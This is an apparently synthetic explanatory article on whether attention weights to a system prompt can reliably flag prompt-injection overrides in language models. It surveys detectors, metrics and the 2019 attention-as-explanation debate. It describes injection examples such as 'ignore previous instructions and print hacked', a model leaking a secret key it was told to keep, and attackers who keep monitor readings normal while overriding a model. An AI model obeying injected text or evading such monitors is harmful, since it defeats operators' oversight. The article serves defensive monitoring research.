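# Is attention to instructions a trustworthy signal that a language model is following them?

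## What does it mean to monitor a model's attention to its instructions?

Almost all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. As a transformer reads and writes text, it computes attention weights, numbers between 0 and 1 that set how strongly each position in the text draws on each earlier one. An operator who runs the model on their own machines can record these weights and add up those that fall on the system prompt or the user's request. This sum, called instruction attention, is a candidate safety signal. If it stays high while the model does what its operator asked and drops when some other instruction takes over, a drop could warn the operator, possibly before the model writes anything.

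The word "attention" can mislead, because in a transformer it refers to a step of arithmetic. A high attention weight on a sentence does not mean that the model has understood or accepted it.

### The arithmetic of attention

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and a stack of layers then revises these vectors in sequence. The model uses the resulting vector at the last position to compute probabilities for the next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats. The pass in which the model reads the prompt, before it writes its first token, is called prefill.

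Each layer of a standard transformer has two parts: a feed-forward network, which transforms the vector at each position separately, and attention, which is the only part that moves information between positions. A system prompt at the top of a long conversation can therefore affect the reply at the bottom only through attention, perhaps via several intermediate positions. This is the main reason to look for signs of instruction-following in attention.

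Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and gave the formula that most models still use. At every position the model multiplies the current vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To find out how much position A should draw on position B, it takes the dot product of A's query with B's key. The values hold the content that then flows from B to A. With the queries, keys and values of all positions stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the whole operation is

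$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key vector. The softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so the weights at any one position are positive and sum to 1. The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores moderate: if the components of query and key are independent with variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$, and very large scores would stall training. When a model generates text, a mask sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero.

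Each layer runs this operation many times in parallel, in units called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The original model, built for translation, had six layers to read the source sentence and six to write the translation. It used eight heads with $d_k=64$ wherever it computed attention. Current models have many more layers and heads. Because every head has its own number at every position, there is no single number for how much a model attends to something.

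### One sequence for instructions and data

A chat application usually sends the model several kinds of text. The developer writes a system prompt, which sets the task and its limits, and the user adds a request. If the model works as an agent, it also receives the outputs of its tools, such as web pages, emails and database records. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that software converts the list of messages into a token sequence, with control tokens to mark who is speaking, so "the chat is still just a sequence of tokens". These markers can differ even between models fine-tuned from the same base, as they do for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Because the boundary between an instruction and a document is also marked by tokens, a model has to learn what those tokens mean.

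Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared language models to an operating system that runs every program with full privileges, and proposed that models defer to the more privileged instruction when two conflict. The usual ranking, according to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), puts system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs. This ranking is coarse because everything within one message type gets equal rank. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a similar "Chain of Command" among OpenAI, developers and users. An authorised instruction here means the system prompt or user task that the model is supposed to follow under such a ranking. Following it can require more than literal compliance. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, calls for models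 to use judgement in situations that their instructions do not address.

An injected instruction is one that an outsider places in text the model was only meant to process. *Attention Tracker* (Hung, Ko and colleagues, 2024), which presents a detector built on attention weights, gives an example. The authorised instruction is to analyse the attitude of a sentence, but in place of the sentence, an attacker has written an instruction to ignore the previous one and print "hacked". An override occurs if the model follows the injected instruction instead of the authorised one, in this case by printing "hacked". Researchers call an injection direct if the attacker types it into the user's prompt, and indirect if it arrives through an outside source such as an email.

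### Defining instruction attention

Write $\alpha^{l,h}_{t,i}$ for the weight that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to token $i$ when it computes position $t$, and let $I$ be the set of tokens that make up the authorised instruction. Instruction attention for that head and position is

$$A^{l,h}_{t}(I)=\sum_{i\in I}\alpha^{l,h}_{t,i}$$

Anyone who wants to build a monitor from this has to settle several things first, and published work settles them differently.

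One choice is the position $t$ at which the monitor reads attention. Hung and colleagues read it at the last token of the prompt, because that token has the most direct influence on the first word of the reply. This reading is available at the end of prefill, in time to block the reply. A monitor can also take a reading at every token the model generates, which would reveal a model that starts well and then drifts, but by then some output exists. Gupta and Tembey (2026) compare five detectors in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* and point out that a score that needs response tokens can support only monitoring or a delayed intervention.

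Monitoring attention also means choosing which heads to measure. Many heads respond to grammar or position and hardly react to a change of instruction, so averaging over all of them dilutes the signal. Hung and colleagues average over a selected few. Using the same selection rule, Gupta and Tembey kept 19 heads in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 12 in Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it, both open-weight models. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead keep a separate figure for every head and train a small classifier to decide which heads matter.

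The remaining choice is between the raw sum and a share. Qin and colleagues divide the prompt into instruction tokens, data tokens and structural tokens (the markers of the chat format). A head's weights on the three groups sum to 1. They then leave the structural tokens out and compute

$$\rho_{l,h}=\frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}}+S_{\text{data}}+\epsilon}$$

where $S_{\text{ins}}$ and $S_{\text{data}}$ are the head's summed weights on instruction and data, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Gupta and Tembey use the same kind of ratio. The focus score of Hung and colleagues is an average of raw sums.

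For example, suppose a prompt has six tokens: a start marker, the two-token instruction "Summarise this", the two-token data "Rain fell", and a marker that opens the reply. At the last position, the query of one head with $d_k=4$ might have dot products of 4, 2, 0, 0, 0 and 0 with the six keys. Dividing by $\sqrt{4}=2$ gives 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, and the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which total 14.11. The instruction gets (2.72 + 1)/14.11 = 0.26 of the total weight and the data gets 2/14.11 = 0.14. The instruction's share of the weight on these two parts is therefore 0.26/(0.26 + 0.14), or 0.65.

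Two more prompts use different data. In the second prompt, which is also harmless, the data is "Snow fell" and the start marker happens to score 3 after scaling instead of 2. In the third, the data is an injected instruction, "Print hacked", and the token "Print" scores 2.

| Data in the prompt | Weight on start marker | Raw instruction attention | Weight on data | Instruction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
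| "Rain fell" | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.65 |
| "Snow fell" | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| "Print hacked" | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.31 |

The harmless "Snow fell" looks worse than the attack when measured by the raw sum, so any alarm threshold that catches the attack also flags "Snow fell". The share puts all three in the right order. The start marker's large weight in this example is realistic, since real models often have such attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a lot of attention regardless of their meaning.

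The share has its own weaknesses. It can exaggerate small shifts in attention. If a head moves an amount of weight $\delta$ from instruction to data, the share falls by $\delta/(S_{\text{ins}}+S_{\text{data}})$, ignoring $\epsilon$. For a head that puts 98 per cent of its weight on structural tokens, a shift of 0.01 therefore lowers the share by 0.5. The share also depends on the length of the data. A head that spreads its weight evenly over 20 instruction tokens and 180 data tokens has a share of 0.10, but with 1,980 data tokens the share is 0.01, even without an attack.

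Neither version accounts for the value vectors, whose size also affects how much a token contributes to the output. Both also require access that many operators lack, to the model's internals and to a record of which tokens are instructions and which are data. Gupta and Tembey also had to run their attention-based detector with slower code, because the optimised routines do not return the attention weights. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B mixes two kinds of layer, and only every fourth layer has full attention weights.

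### Four events a monitor might report

"The monitor detected an injection" can mean several things. The weakest is that the input contains an injected instruction, whatever the model does with it. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) use this meaning to label their data in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. They count a turn as exposed if the latest tool result contains an attack, even if the agent ignores it.

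The model may also recognise the injection, meaning that it represents it internally as suspicious or in conflict with its task. A model that recognises an injection may still fail to resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite an analysis by Dong and colleagues of 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B encountered an injection and a hidden-state probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) flagged it. In 47.0 per cent of these turns, the model named the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action. In another 30.9 per cent, it did not discuss the risk in its reasoning.

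A third event is influence, where the injected text changes the computation that produces the reply. The fourth is compliance, where the model does what the injected text demands. An example from Gupta and Tembey's data shows influence without compliance. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B received meeting notes with an embedded demand to reveal its system prompt. It declined and offered a summary of the meeting. The injected text influenced the output, since there would have been no refusal without it, but the model did not comply. In another case, the same model was told to keep a key secret and translate a passage into Spanish. The passage asked for the key, and the model replied with only the key. Gupta and Tembey count an attack as successful only in cases like the second, where the response visibly and materially carries out the attacker's request.

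Attention weights seem closest to influence, since they govern which text feeds into the reply, but an operator mostly cares about compliance. If there is no attacker and the operator only wants to know whether a model respects, say, a word limit in its system prompt, the presence and recognition of an injection are irrelevant. Influence still doesn't guarantee compliance, because a model can use the sentence that states the limit and still write too much.

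### Measuring a detector

A detector gives each input a score, and AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one. If three overrides score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four ordinary prompts score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, with higher meaning more suspicious, then the override scores higher in eleven of the twelve pairs, all but 0.4 against 0.6. The AUROC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. An attention monitor's scores need their sign flipped first, because low attention to the instructions is what counts as suspicious.

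To act on the scores, an operator must choose a threshold. At 0.35, the detector catches all three overrides but raises a false alarm on one of the four ordinary prompts, so its false negative rate is 0 and its false positive rate is 25 per cent. At 0.65, the false alarm disappears, but the detector misses one of the three overrides. The AUROC is the same at both thresholds, so a high AUROC does not by itself show that a detector is usable.

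All these figures depend on what counts as a negative. Qin and colleagues sort inputs into clean prompts, injected prompts that the model resists, and injected prompts that override its instructions. They report a separate false positive rate for the resisted group, because refusing one of those prompts loses a task the model would have completed correctly. For example, a detector might score every injected prompt 1 and every clean prompt 0. On 100 clean prompts, 80 resisted injections and 20 overrides, it would have a false positive rate of zero on clean prompts and miss no overrides, but it would block all 80 resisted injections unnecessarily. Its AUROC would be 1.0 for overrides against clean prompts but 0.5 for overrides against resisted injections, with ties counted as half, because its scores contain no information about which attacks work.

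### What "trustworthy" could require

In the least demanding sense, attention to instructions is trustworthy if it predicts compliance or override well enough for an operator to act on, given the kinds of prompts the operator expects. A correlation is enough for this, and AUROC and error rates are the right measures.

A signal can pass that test without reflecting a cause of the model's behaviour. Forceful, repetitive wording might draw attention to itself and separately cause the model to stray from its instructions. Attention and behaviour would then be correlated although neither caused the other. To test for a cause, researchers block attention from chosen positions to the instruction (attention knockout), or raise and lower it while the model runs (attention steering), and observe whether behaviour changes.

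The third requirement is that the signal stays reliable with new models and prompt formats and, above all, against an adversary who wants to defeat it. Gupta and Tembey strengthened some of their attacks, but the process that rewrote them used only the target model's behaviour and never a detector's score. Qin and colleagues, in one set of experiments, let the attacker see their classifiers' scores, so only their study tests the detector itself against an adaptive attack. Gupta and Tembey list such attacks, along with causal interventions, as future work.

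How closely attention must be tied to instruction-following depends on the use. A correlation is probably enough for a developer debugging a system prompt. But if an operator lets an agent make payments and relies on attention readings to stop it when an email has taken control, attackers have a reason to keep those readings normal during the override. If attention accompanies the override without helping to cause it, nothing obvious prevents them from doing this.

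## What did the debate over attention as explanation establish?

Researchers used attention weights to explain model outputs before anyone used them to look for injected instructions. They would shade each word of a text by its attention weight and present the darkest words as the reason for the model's output. In 2019, three papers tested whether these heat maps can be trusted as explanations. The papers examined single words rather than whole instructions, but their results are relevant to any monitor that treats attention as a record of what the model used.

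These papers mostly studied recurrent text classifiers, not transformers. A recurrent network reads a text word by word and updates a vector as it goes. The usual type in the debate, the BiLSTM, reads in both directions, so its vector for each word (the hidden state, $h_t$) can hold information from the entire text. A single attention layer then gives each word one weight $\alpha_t$, and the classifier makes its prediction from the weighted average of the hidden states:

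$$\hat{y}=\sigma\Big(\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is a vector of learned parameters and $\sigma$ turns the score into a probability. Such a model has no heads or layers to choose between, so each text has exactly one heat map.

### Different weights, same prediction

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention explains predictions, the attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. To test this, they trained BiLSTM models to classify the sentiment of film reviews, sort news stories, find diagnoses in hospital discharge notes, answer questions, and decide whether one sentence follows from another.

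To check for agreement, they computed a gradient for each word, which measures how strongly the output reacts to a small change in that word while the attention weights stay fixed. They then ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient and compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of word pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. The average τ for the BiLSTM models ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For IMDB film reviews it was 0.37, which means that the rankings agreed on about 68 per cent of pairs (ignoring ties), compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. When they instead ranked words by how much the output changed with each word left out, the average τ was similar, from 0.05 to 0.44.

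τ depended heavily on the encoder. When Jain and Wallace replaced the recurrent network, a BiLSTM, with a simple layer that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. They suspected that the BiLSTM had caused the lower values, because each of its hidden states can depend on every word, while the heat map shows the attention on that state as attention to a single word.

Gradients and leave-one-out scores correlated better with each other than attention did with either, by 0.2 or more on average. A long tail of irrelevant words could lower τ by adding noise, but that noise should also lower the τ between gradients and leave-one-out scores. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients, too, are an imperfect measure of importance.

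For the other half of the argument, they kept the hidden states fixed and changed only the attention weights. They shuffled each text's weights 100 times and took the median change in the output, which was often tiny even when one word had originally held most of the attention. They also searched for adversarial weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but moved the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference between the two sets of weights with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 when the sets are identical to about 0.69 when they fall on entirely different words. For many texts, the adversarial weights came close to that maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the adversarial ones "was", and the model's output was 0.01 with both.

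Part of this follows from the formula. Let $s_t=\theta\cdot h_t$ be the score that word $t$ would produce alone, so that the total score is $\sum_t\alpha_t s_t$. If three words have scores of 3, 2 and 1, the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0) both give a total of 2. They put their weight on different words but produce the same prediction. An average IMDB review has 179 words, and its weights need only sum to 1 and produce the right total, so a great many sets of weights give the same prediction. If the recurrent network has spread its prediction across all the hidden states, the scores $s_t$ are nearly equal and almost any weights give about the same total.

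In one exception, disturbing a model's attention did change its output when it predicted diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words give strong evidence of the disease. An injected instruction may be more like this case than like a film review, since it often occupies only a sentence or two.

### Removing inputs in order of attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test, asking only whether attention weights rank the hidden states by importance, regardless of which words those states came from. In classifiers trained to predict question topics and review ratings, they set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and reran the final layer.

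Serrano and Smith found that removing the item with the highest attention weight nearly always changed the output probabilities more than removing a random item, but seldom changed the decision. On Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics, they tested a recurrent model whose last attention layer weighs whole sentences, usually ten or fewer. Removing the top sentence changed the predicted topic in 9.2 per cent of cases, and removing a random one did so in 1.8 per cent. In 89.6 per cent, neither removal changed the topic. They attribute this partly to redundancy, since several sentences in a question about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

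They therefore removed items in order of attention, from the highest weight down, and counted how many removals it took to flip the decision. If attention ranks importance well, no other order should flip the decision much sooner. Removing items by attention took fewer removals than removing them at random, but removing them by gradient often took fewer still. In 10 of the 16 models with an encoder, the gradient order flipped the decision sooner than the attention order on more than half of the test texts. In all 16, the gradient order was quicker on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention order was. In models that attended over hundreds of words, the decision often didn't flip until a large part of the text had been removed, so a heat map with a few dark words seems misleading.

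These results also depended on the encoder. Decisions flipped sooner when each hidden state drew only on neighbouring words, and in models with no encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients, or better. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance and "by no means a fail-safe indicator".

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the conclusion drawn from the altered weights. A trained model computes its attention weights from the hidden states, using parameters learned along with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace instead picked new weights for each text separately, without computing them from the hidden states. An alternative model would need one set of parameters that generates suitable weights for every text, and nobody had shown that such parameters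 exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected to the demand that an explanation be unique, because a text can support several explanations of one prediction without any of them being false.

*Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTM classifiers. One test fixed all the attention weights at equal values and retrained the model. On the diabetes task, this lowered F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 0.775 to 0.706. On the AG News dataset, F1 only fell from 0.964 to 0.960. The model hardly needed attention for that task, so we can learn little about attention in general by altering its weights there. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) likewise found that learned attention made no real difference to text classification, and warned against drawing wider conclusions from that task.

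Another test compared eight models, trained identically except for their random starting values, to measure how much attention varies without an adversary. Attention was surprisingly stable on the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST). But for patients without diabetes, it varied so much that an adversary's ability to find very different weights is less impressive.

They also trained an entire second model to imitate the predictions of the first while moving its attention elsewhere. For each text, the training minimised

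$$\text{TVD}(\hat{y}_a,\hat{y}_b)-\lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

where TVD is the gap between the two models' predictions, KL is a measure of the gap between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second gap counts. On IMDB, with $\lambda$ at 0.001, the new model's attention differed from the original's by an average of 0.615 out of a possible 0.69. Its predictions differed by only 0.022 on average, and its F1 was 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. So a consistent adversarial model does exist, although across the datasets the separate weights for each text had greatly exaggerated how cheaply attention can move.

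In the remaining test, Wiegreffe and Pinter examined whether a set of weights points to useful words. They trained a small network that processes each word without its context and combines the words using weights supplied from outside. The table gives the network's F1 score with weights from four sources.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
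| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The small network did better with the original model's weights than with weights it learned itself. It did much worse with the adversarial weights on three of the four tasks. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that ordinary training gives attention a meaningful link to the words.

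That is a fair reading, but the diagnostic links the weights to the task and does not establish that the BiLSTM relied on the highlighted words. The IMDB results even suggest that it need not. The adversarial model classified reviews as well as the original, although its attention pointed to words that were nearly useless on their own. Presumably its hidden states at those positions carried information from other words. Wiegreffe and Pinter themselves said that their adversarial models should worry anyone who wants attention to provide a single faithful explanation.

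### Faithful and plausible explanations

Much of the disagreement depends on what an explanation is for. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output. A heat map that highlights "waste" in a bad review is plausible because a human reader would have picked the same word, but it is unfaithful if the model used something else. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the worst case may be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation.

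Jain and Wallace had good reason to worry about alternative sets of attention weights if the aim is faithfulness, but the existence of other heat maps is no objection if plausibility is enough. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspecting heat maps, because they do not know how the model works. Researchers have to test the model, for example by deleting the supposedly important inputs. Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies, so a critic can always find an input on which it fails. They would prefer researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

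*The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) recommends saliency methods instead of attention for developers who want to know which words a prediction depended on, because these methods were designed for that purpose. One such method multiplies each word's vector by the gradient of the output with respect to that vector. Another, occlusion, blanks out one word at a time and records the change in output, which takes $n+1$ runs for a text of $n$ words. Saliency methods typically cover the whole computation from input to output, while attention weights describe a single step, where each word's representation may already contain information from other words. Bastings and Filippova also find it odd to grade attention by its agreement with gradients when one could use the gradients themselves.

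They acknowledge that saliency methods have faults. Blanking out a word may produce text unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because the input is strange rather than because the word mattered. They also allow that attention may serve as an explanation for other users and purposes.

The choice between attention and gradient saliency is less clear for a run-time monitor. The model computes attention in its forward pass anyway, whereas a gradient also needs a backward pass, which adds time and memory to every request. A saliency score also has to be computed for a particular output. At the end of prefill the reply does not exist yet, so the monitor would have to use a stand-in, such as the most probable first token.

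### Why a monitor needs less than an explanation, and also more

Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical example to show that a signal can be useful without being faithful. A system highlights random content words whenever the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. All its heat maps misrepresent the model's reasoning, but users would still make better decisions with them because they would trust the sensible-looking maps more. An operator could even detect every error by checking whether the system highlighted punctuation.

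A drop in attention to an instruction can indicate an override even if attention does not cause it. The weak correlations that Jain and Wallace reported in 2019 do not rule this out, because they concern how words rank within one text, while a monitor adds up the weights over a whole instruction and compares the total between prompts. That total can be informative even when the ranking of individual words is mostly noise.

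But an alarm has to keep working after the operator sets its threshold, and a correlation alone does not guarantee that. The invented alarm fails as soon as someone changes the highlighting rule. Similarly, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models whose attention differed greatly from the original model's while their predictions stayed almost the same. A threshold tuned on the original would be unreliable for such a replacement, and ordinary tests of the outputs would not reveal the problem. On some data, a new random seed was enough to shift attention considerably. Recalibrating an attention monitor after every fine-tuning or update would be prudent, even if the model seems to behave as before.

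The debate established less about outside attackers. Jain and Wallace wrote new attention weights directly into the model, but someone who plants an instruction in an email controls only the text. Wiegreffe and Pinter controlled training, as did Pruthi and colleagues, who, according to Bastings and Filippova, trained models to put little attention on words the models demonstrably relied on. These experiments don't show whether text alone can make a model override its instructions while its attention stays normal. Jain and Wallace, like Serrano and Smith, changed the attention and checked whether the output stayed the same. An operator has more to fear from the opposite case, in which the behaviour changes but the attention does not.

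### From one attention layer to hundreds of heads

Current chat models are mostly decoders, transformers that generate text from left to right. Some of their differences from the classifiers of 2019 strengthen the case for treating attention as explanation, and others weaken it. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) extends the debate to text generation, using small base models. One of them, Llama-3.2-3B, has 28 layers with 24 heads each, so at every position it computes 672 sets of attention weights where a BiLSTM classifier has one.

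Attention is the only way a transformer moves information between words, whereas a recurrent network can do so without it. The complaint that models barely need attention therefore does not carry over to transformers. Bastings and Filippova report that even in older translation systems, replacing the learned weights with equal ones substantially reduced performance. There is also less freedom to rearrange the weights without changing the output when that output is richer than a yes-or-no verdict. Wiegreffe and Pinter noticed this in the 2019 data, where shuffling the weights disturbed question answering on news articles more than it disturbed the binary tasks.

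The mixing of information does carry over to transformers, where it happens again at every layer. It works only forward, because the mask stops each position from drawing on later ones. A system prompt's positions therefore cannot contain anything from an email further down, so attention to them is attention to the prompt itself or to what preceded it. But the email's positions can contain information from the system prompt, so low attention to the instruction's own tokens does not prove that the model has stopped using the instruction.

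Several recent papers revisit the question for large language models. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) casts doubt on attention maps as evidence of how a model reasons from token to token, and *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews how such doubts led researchers to move from observing attention heads to switching them off. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is more favourable. It scores input tokens by how consistently they receive the maximal attention across layers, and reports that this is about as faithful as more complex methods, with 22 per cent less GPU memory and 30 per cent lower latency.

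Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ran a deletion test much like that of Serrano and Smith on Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B. They ranked tokens by four measures, blanked out the top or bottom of each ranking at every layer, and recorded how much worse the model became at predicting text. Raw attention was less reliable than the other three measures, which also took account of the value vectors that attention combines. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weight alone explained 5.5 per cent of the variance in how much tokens contributed to a layer's output, by the paper's own measure of contribution. Without the first token, which is typically an attention sink, the figure rose to 44.9 per cent. This favours monitors that leave sinks out of the sum, but attention weight still left more than half of the variance unexplained.

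How a monitor combines the heads may matter just as much. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, wanted to predict which parts of a prompt influence a response, meaning that the response becomes less probable if the model cannot see them. They scored each part $s$ of the prompt as

$$\text{score}(s)=\sum_{l,h}\theta_{l,h}\,A_{l,h}(s)$$

where $A_{l,h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $l$ gives to that part, averaged over the tokens of the response, and $\theta_{l,h}$ is a coefficient for that head. To learn the coefficients, they took 2,000 examples, hid a random half or so of the tokens in each 32 times, and recorded how the probability of the response changed. This costs about as much as 64,000 runs of the model, but only once. A new response then needs no deletions at all.

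Plain averaging over heads worked poorly on Phi-3.5-mini. When the heads were weighted by learned coefficients, attention predicted the effect of hiding text about as well as methods that run many deletions for every new example, both on that model and on Llama-3.1-8B. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions did about as well as those learned from the task at hand. So averaged attention has performed poorly partly because of the averaging. This matters for detectors because some still average over everything. *AgentWatcher* (2026) does this in its monitor for injected instructions and notes that the result can be noisy for single tokens.

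This is the debate's most encouraging result for operators, though it concerns influence on the model's output, not compliance with instructions. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested summaries, question answering and written reasoning, using prompts that contained no attacks.

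## Why can attention and influence come apart inside a transformer?

An attention weight sets the proportion in which a head mixes one token's vector into another position. The token's influence on the reply also depends on the vector's length, whether the vector already holds content from other tokens, and whether other heads carry the same content.

### Weight times value

A token with an attention weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the head's output. A token with a weight of 0.4 and a value vector of length 1 adds a vector of length 0.4, nearly seven times as long, although a heat map of attention weights would show it as less important.

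Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, built a method on this point, norm-based analysis. They rewrote a head's output at position $i$ as

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{i,j}\,f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=(xW^V+b^V)W^O$$

where $x_j$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $j$, $W^V$ and $b^V$ turn it into a value, and $W^O$ converts that value back to the size of the model's main vectors. The length, or norm, of $\alpha_{i,j}f(x_j)$ then measures how much token $j$ adds.

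They tested this on BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer that reads text in both directions. Many of its heads put large weights on the marker that separates two paragraphs. For that marker, the weight and the length of $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69, so the heads that attended to it most tended to get the shortest vectors from it. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06. They then used attention in a German-to-English translation model to work out which German word each English word came from. The best layer's error score was 29.8 with raw weights and 25.0 with norms, compared with 28.4 for fast_align, a dedicated alignment program.

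A vector's norm is still an imperfect measure of its influence. Two long vectors can cancel each other if they point in opposite directions, and later layers may not use a long vector's direction.

In some newer designs, a head's output also depends on a gate. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, trained models in which the gate multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 after the model has computed the attention weights. For values of equal length, a head with a weight of 0.9 on the instruction and a gate of 0.05 passes on less of the instruction (0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045) than a head with a weight of 0.2 and a gate of 0.8 (0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16).

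### Different weights, same output

Knowing every value vector is not enough to recover a head's attention weights from its output. Suppose the instruction has two tokens, with values (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the data has two tokens, with values (1, 1) and (0, 0). Weights of 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 give the output (0.5, 0.5), and so do weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. The instruction gets 0.8 of the attention in the first case and 0.2 in the second, but the rest of the model receives the same vector from the head.

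Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that, once a text is long enough, there are in general other attention weights that give the same output. With $n$ tokens and value vectors of $d$ components, the weights can change in at least $n-d-1$ independent directions without affecting the output. A small enough step in any of these directions keeps every weight positive and their sum at 1. For a prompt of 2,000 tokens and a head with 128-component values, there are at least 1,871 such directions.

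Brunner and colleagues therefore subtracted the part of the weights that has no effect and called the remainder effective attention. BERT's value vectors have 64 components, and on texts shorter than 64 tokens, effective and raw attention were identical. On longer texts, their correlation fell as the text grew. In the middle layers, effective attention lacked raw attention's peak on BERT's separator marker. However, effective attention can be negative, so it no longer divides a total of 1 among the tokens. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another correction, meant to solve this problem and still give unique weights. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) instead lengthens the model's value vectors so that the weights stay unique for longer texts.

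The theorem means that an operator cannot tell what a head passed on from a high or low attention reading alone. The theorem is less of a problem for monitoring than it sounds, though, because Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to hand-picked weights also applies here.

### Sinks at the start of the prompt

Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1 at every position, even when no earlier token is relevant. In most models, much of this weight goes to the first token. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In LLaMA3-8B Base, 99 per cent of heads had a sink on natural text and 91 per cent on random tokens. The results for the chat version were almost the same, so training a model to follow instructions does little to remove sinks.

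Larger models may have stronger attention sinks. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a stricter threshold of 0.8 and found that 46 per cent of heads passed it in Llama 3.1 8B, 73 per cent in the 70B model and 78 per cent in the 405B model. They argue that sinks are useful because they limit mixing between tokens, and too much mixing would make the tokens' vectors too similar in a deep model. For example, one head in the first layer of Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token when it is an apostrophe, and otherwise puts its weight on the start token. The start token's value vector is the shortest and the apostrophe's is the longest, so the head has almost no effect unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

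Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, found that sink tokens had short value vectors in all five Llama, Gemma and Mistral models they measured. The median length was 0.05 to 0.30 times that of a typical value vector in the same head. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, accordingly defines a sink as a token that receives much attention but contributes little.

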